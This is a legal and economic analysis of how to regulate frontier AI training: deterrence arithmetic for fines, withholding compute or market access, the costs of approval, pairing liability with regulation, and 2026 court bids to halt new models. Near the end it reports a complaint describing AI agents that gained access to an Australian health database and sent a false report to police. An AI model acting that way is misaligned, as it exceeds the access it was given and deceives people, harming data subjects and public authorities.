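Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with US President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord has no mandatory timeline and no sanction for breaking it (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

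### What a regulator can withhold

A rule that applies before training can have the same weakness as liability. If the only penalty for training without a required approval is a later fine, a developer can train anyway and keep the gain. With a gain of $4 billion and a 25% chance of enforcement, the fine must exceed $16 billion to deter the developer. Requiring approval helps somewhat because a missing approval is easier to prove than a harm. If that raises the chance of enforcement to 90%, the necessary fine falls to about $4.44 billion, which is still far more than existing AI laws allow for a company of Anthropic's size.

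A much smaller fine is enough if the regulator can withhold something the developer needs. Suppose data centres refuse to run large jobs without approval, and this stops 90% of attempts to train illegally. A developer that is stopped gains nothing, which has the same effect in the deterrence formula as recovering the whole gain. If the regulator also fines every developer it stops, the fine only has to exceed $0.44 billion, a tenth of what it would need to be if those developers kept the gain. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic in 2027, at least $993 million, would then deter the violation as long as the approval requirement stopped more than about 80% of attempts.

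Withholding chips also works on developers that fines do not deter. A founder who underestimates the chance of a penalty, or is willing to pay it, still can't train a large model without chips. A developer that expects the check to stop its rivals too has less reason to fear that obeying will put it behind.

Computing power is probably the most effective resource to withhold, because chips are physical and the largest training runs need many of them. However, a developer that owns its data centres has no supplier that could refuse it access. A regulator could make compliance a condition of buying new chips, but the developer could still misuse those it already had.

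A licensing requirement has little effect by itself, since a developer can train a model without a licence. It has more effect if cloud providers, insurers or business customers refuse to deal with an unlicensed developer. A legislature could require them to refuse, which would give the regulator more ways to find violations.

Withholding market access blocks only the sales in that market. If the EU accounted for a quarter of the $4 billion gain and the Commission had a 0.9 chance of keeping the model out from the start, the fine would still have to exceed about $3.4 billion, because the developer could sell the model elsewhere and use it to build better ones. Withholding access is a stronger threat if the Commission can also keep out later models until the developer complies, because the developer risks losing sales unrelated to the original violation.

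### The case against requiring approval

The strongest objection is that regulators don't know enough to make these decisions. Curl and Rozenshtein compare an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what people use it for. A regulator judging a general-purpose model before its release has to guess how people will use it. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Gregory Smith as a supporter of licensing, and Neel Guha and colleagues as critics who question whether it is technically and institutionally feasible.

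Wrongly stopping safe training runs could be expensive. Suppose developers propose 100 runs, two of which are dangerous, and reviewers stop 90% of the dangerous runs but also 10% of the safe ones. On average, they stop 1.8 dangerous runs and 9.8 safe ones. If each wrongful stop costs $200 million, roughly the cost of a 100-day delay for a company of Anthropic's size, the total is nearly $2 billion. The reviews are then worth having only if the average dangerous run would do more than about $1.1 billion of harm. A catastrophe could easily do that much harm, but many ordinary violations would not. The $200 million also leaves out what users lose while they wait, which could be much more if the model would have helped to develop medicines.

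Large developers may benefit from the rules too. A $20 million review adds 4% to the cost of a $500 million model but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. Computing thresholds reduce this problem by exempting smaller models, though a start-up would eventually have to cross them to catch up with the leaders. The leaders would also have more experience with the regulator and more money for lobbyists.

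Developers could also move the work abroad. A country can require approval for training only if it has power over the company, the staff or the data centre. The EU's market rules are harder to avoid because they apply to foreign developers that sell to Europeans, but a developer could choose to give up European customers. Moving a cluster of 100,000 chips is slow and expensive, and few countries have enough spare electricity, so developers can more credibly threaten to build future data centres abroad than to move existing ones.

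Developers would have trouble replacing such rules with an agreement among themselves. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" and slow down together. The plaintiffs call this an illegal restraint of competition (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). A legislature could impose the same slowdown on all of them without this antitrust risk.

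### Using regulation and liability together

Shavell concluded that society should generally use both regulation and liability. A regulator can set minimum standards for risks it understands, and liability gives companies a reason to take precautions that only they know about.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Under negligence law, a company often can't be sure how much care a court will require, so it may take too little or too much. A legal minimum can correct for too little care. They found that when the law combines liability with regulation, the minimum should be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of liability already provides some of the incentive to take care.

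For example, suppose the ideal spending on containing a model during tests is $50 million, but a developer plans to spend only $20 million because it expects lenient courts. A $40 million minimum closes most of the gap, and the threat of damages may persuade the developer to spend more. If the regulator has overestimated the ideal amount, this minimum also does less harm than a $50 million one.

This argument weakens when the developer couldn't pay for the harm, because liability then gives it little reason to exceed the minimum. For catastrophic risks, the minimum has to be close to the ideal, and setting it there again depends on how much the regulator knows.

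If courts treated compliance with the rules as a complete defense, a developer would have no financial reason to do more, even after discovering a danger the regulator had missed. Shavell therefore thought compliance should not automatically protect a company. Rules can also help plaintiffs, because a developer that skipped a mandatory test will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

Curl and Rozenshtein also expect effective regulation to combine prevention with responses to harm. They point out that developers initially pay for precautions and usually pass the cost to customers, but when prevention fails, victims bear the loss until a court compensates them.

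### Asking a court to halt development

Where legislatures have not required approval, some plaintiffs have asked courts to act in advance. On September 28, 2026, Florida asked a state judge for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards while the state's lawsuit against the company continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state argued that OpenAI's own leaders had endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

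After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports, but that doesn't show that the motion caused the pause. In mid-November, more than six weeks after the filing, the judge had not ruled. A developer can complete a training run in weeks or months, so even that wait can be too long.

Four nonprofit groups asked for much more when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, under California's unfair-competition law. EconoTimes reports that they want the judge to bar these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research towards more capable ones.

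The plaintiffs' main evidence is what the companies and their leaders have said. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also describes AI agents that gained access to an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They conclude that the companies can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

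No statute forbids a company to train a more capable model, so the advocacy groups suing AI companies to freeze new models need another legal basis. They argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, and they list five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny. Two of these, building systems that improve themselves and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, could be unlawful under their theory before any harm occurs. The groups must also show that the conduct affected them, and they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

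A judge may well consider this a decision for the legislature. The order would need a way to compare models, since a new one might be better at mathematics and worse at cyberattacks, and a judge has even less technical help than the Commission gets from its 36 staff. The order would bind only five groups of companies while their competitors carried on. It would block lawful gains as well as unlawful ones, and let the companies keep the weights they already had.

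If the companies obeyed it, the order would still prevent future gains more completely than any remedy a court could impose after training. California's unfair-competition law sets a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each day that someone intentionally violates an injunction. A year of forbidden training would therefore cost at most about $2.2 million, too little to deter a leading developer. But a judge can also jail people who defy an order, and executives can't shift that penalty to shareholders as they can a fine.
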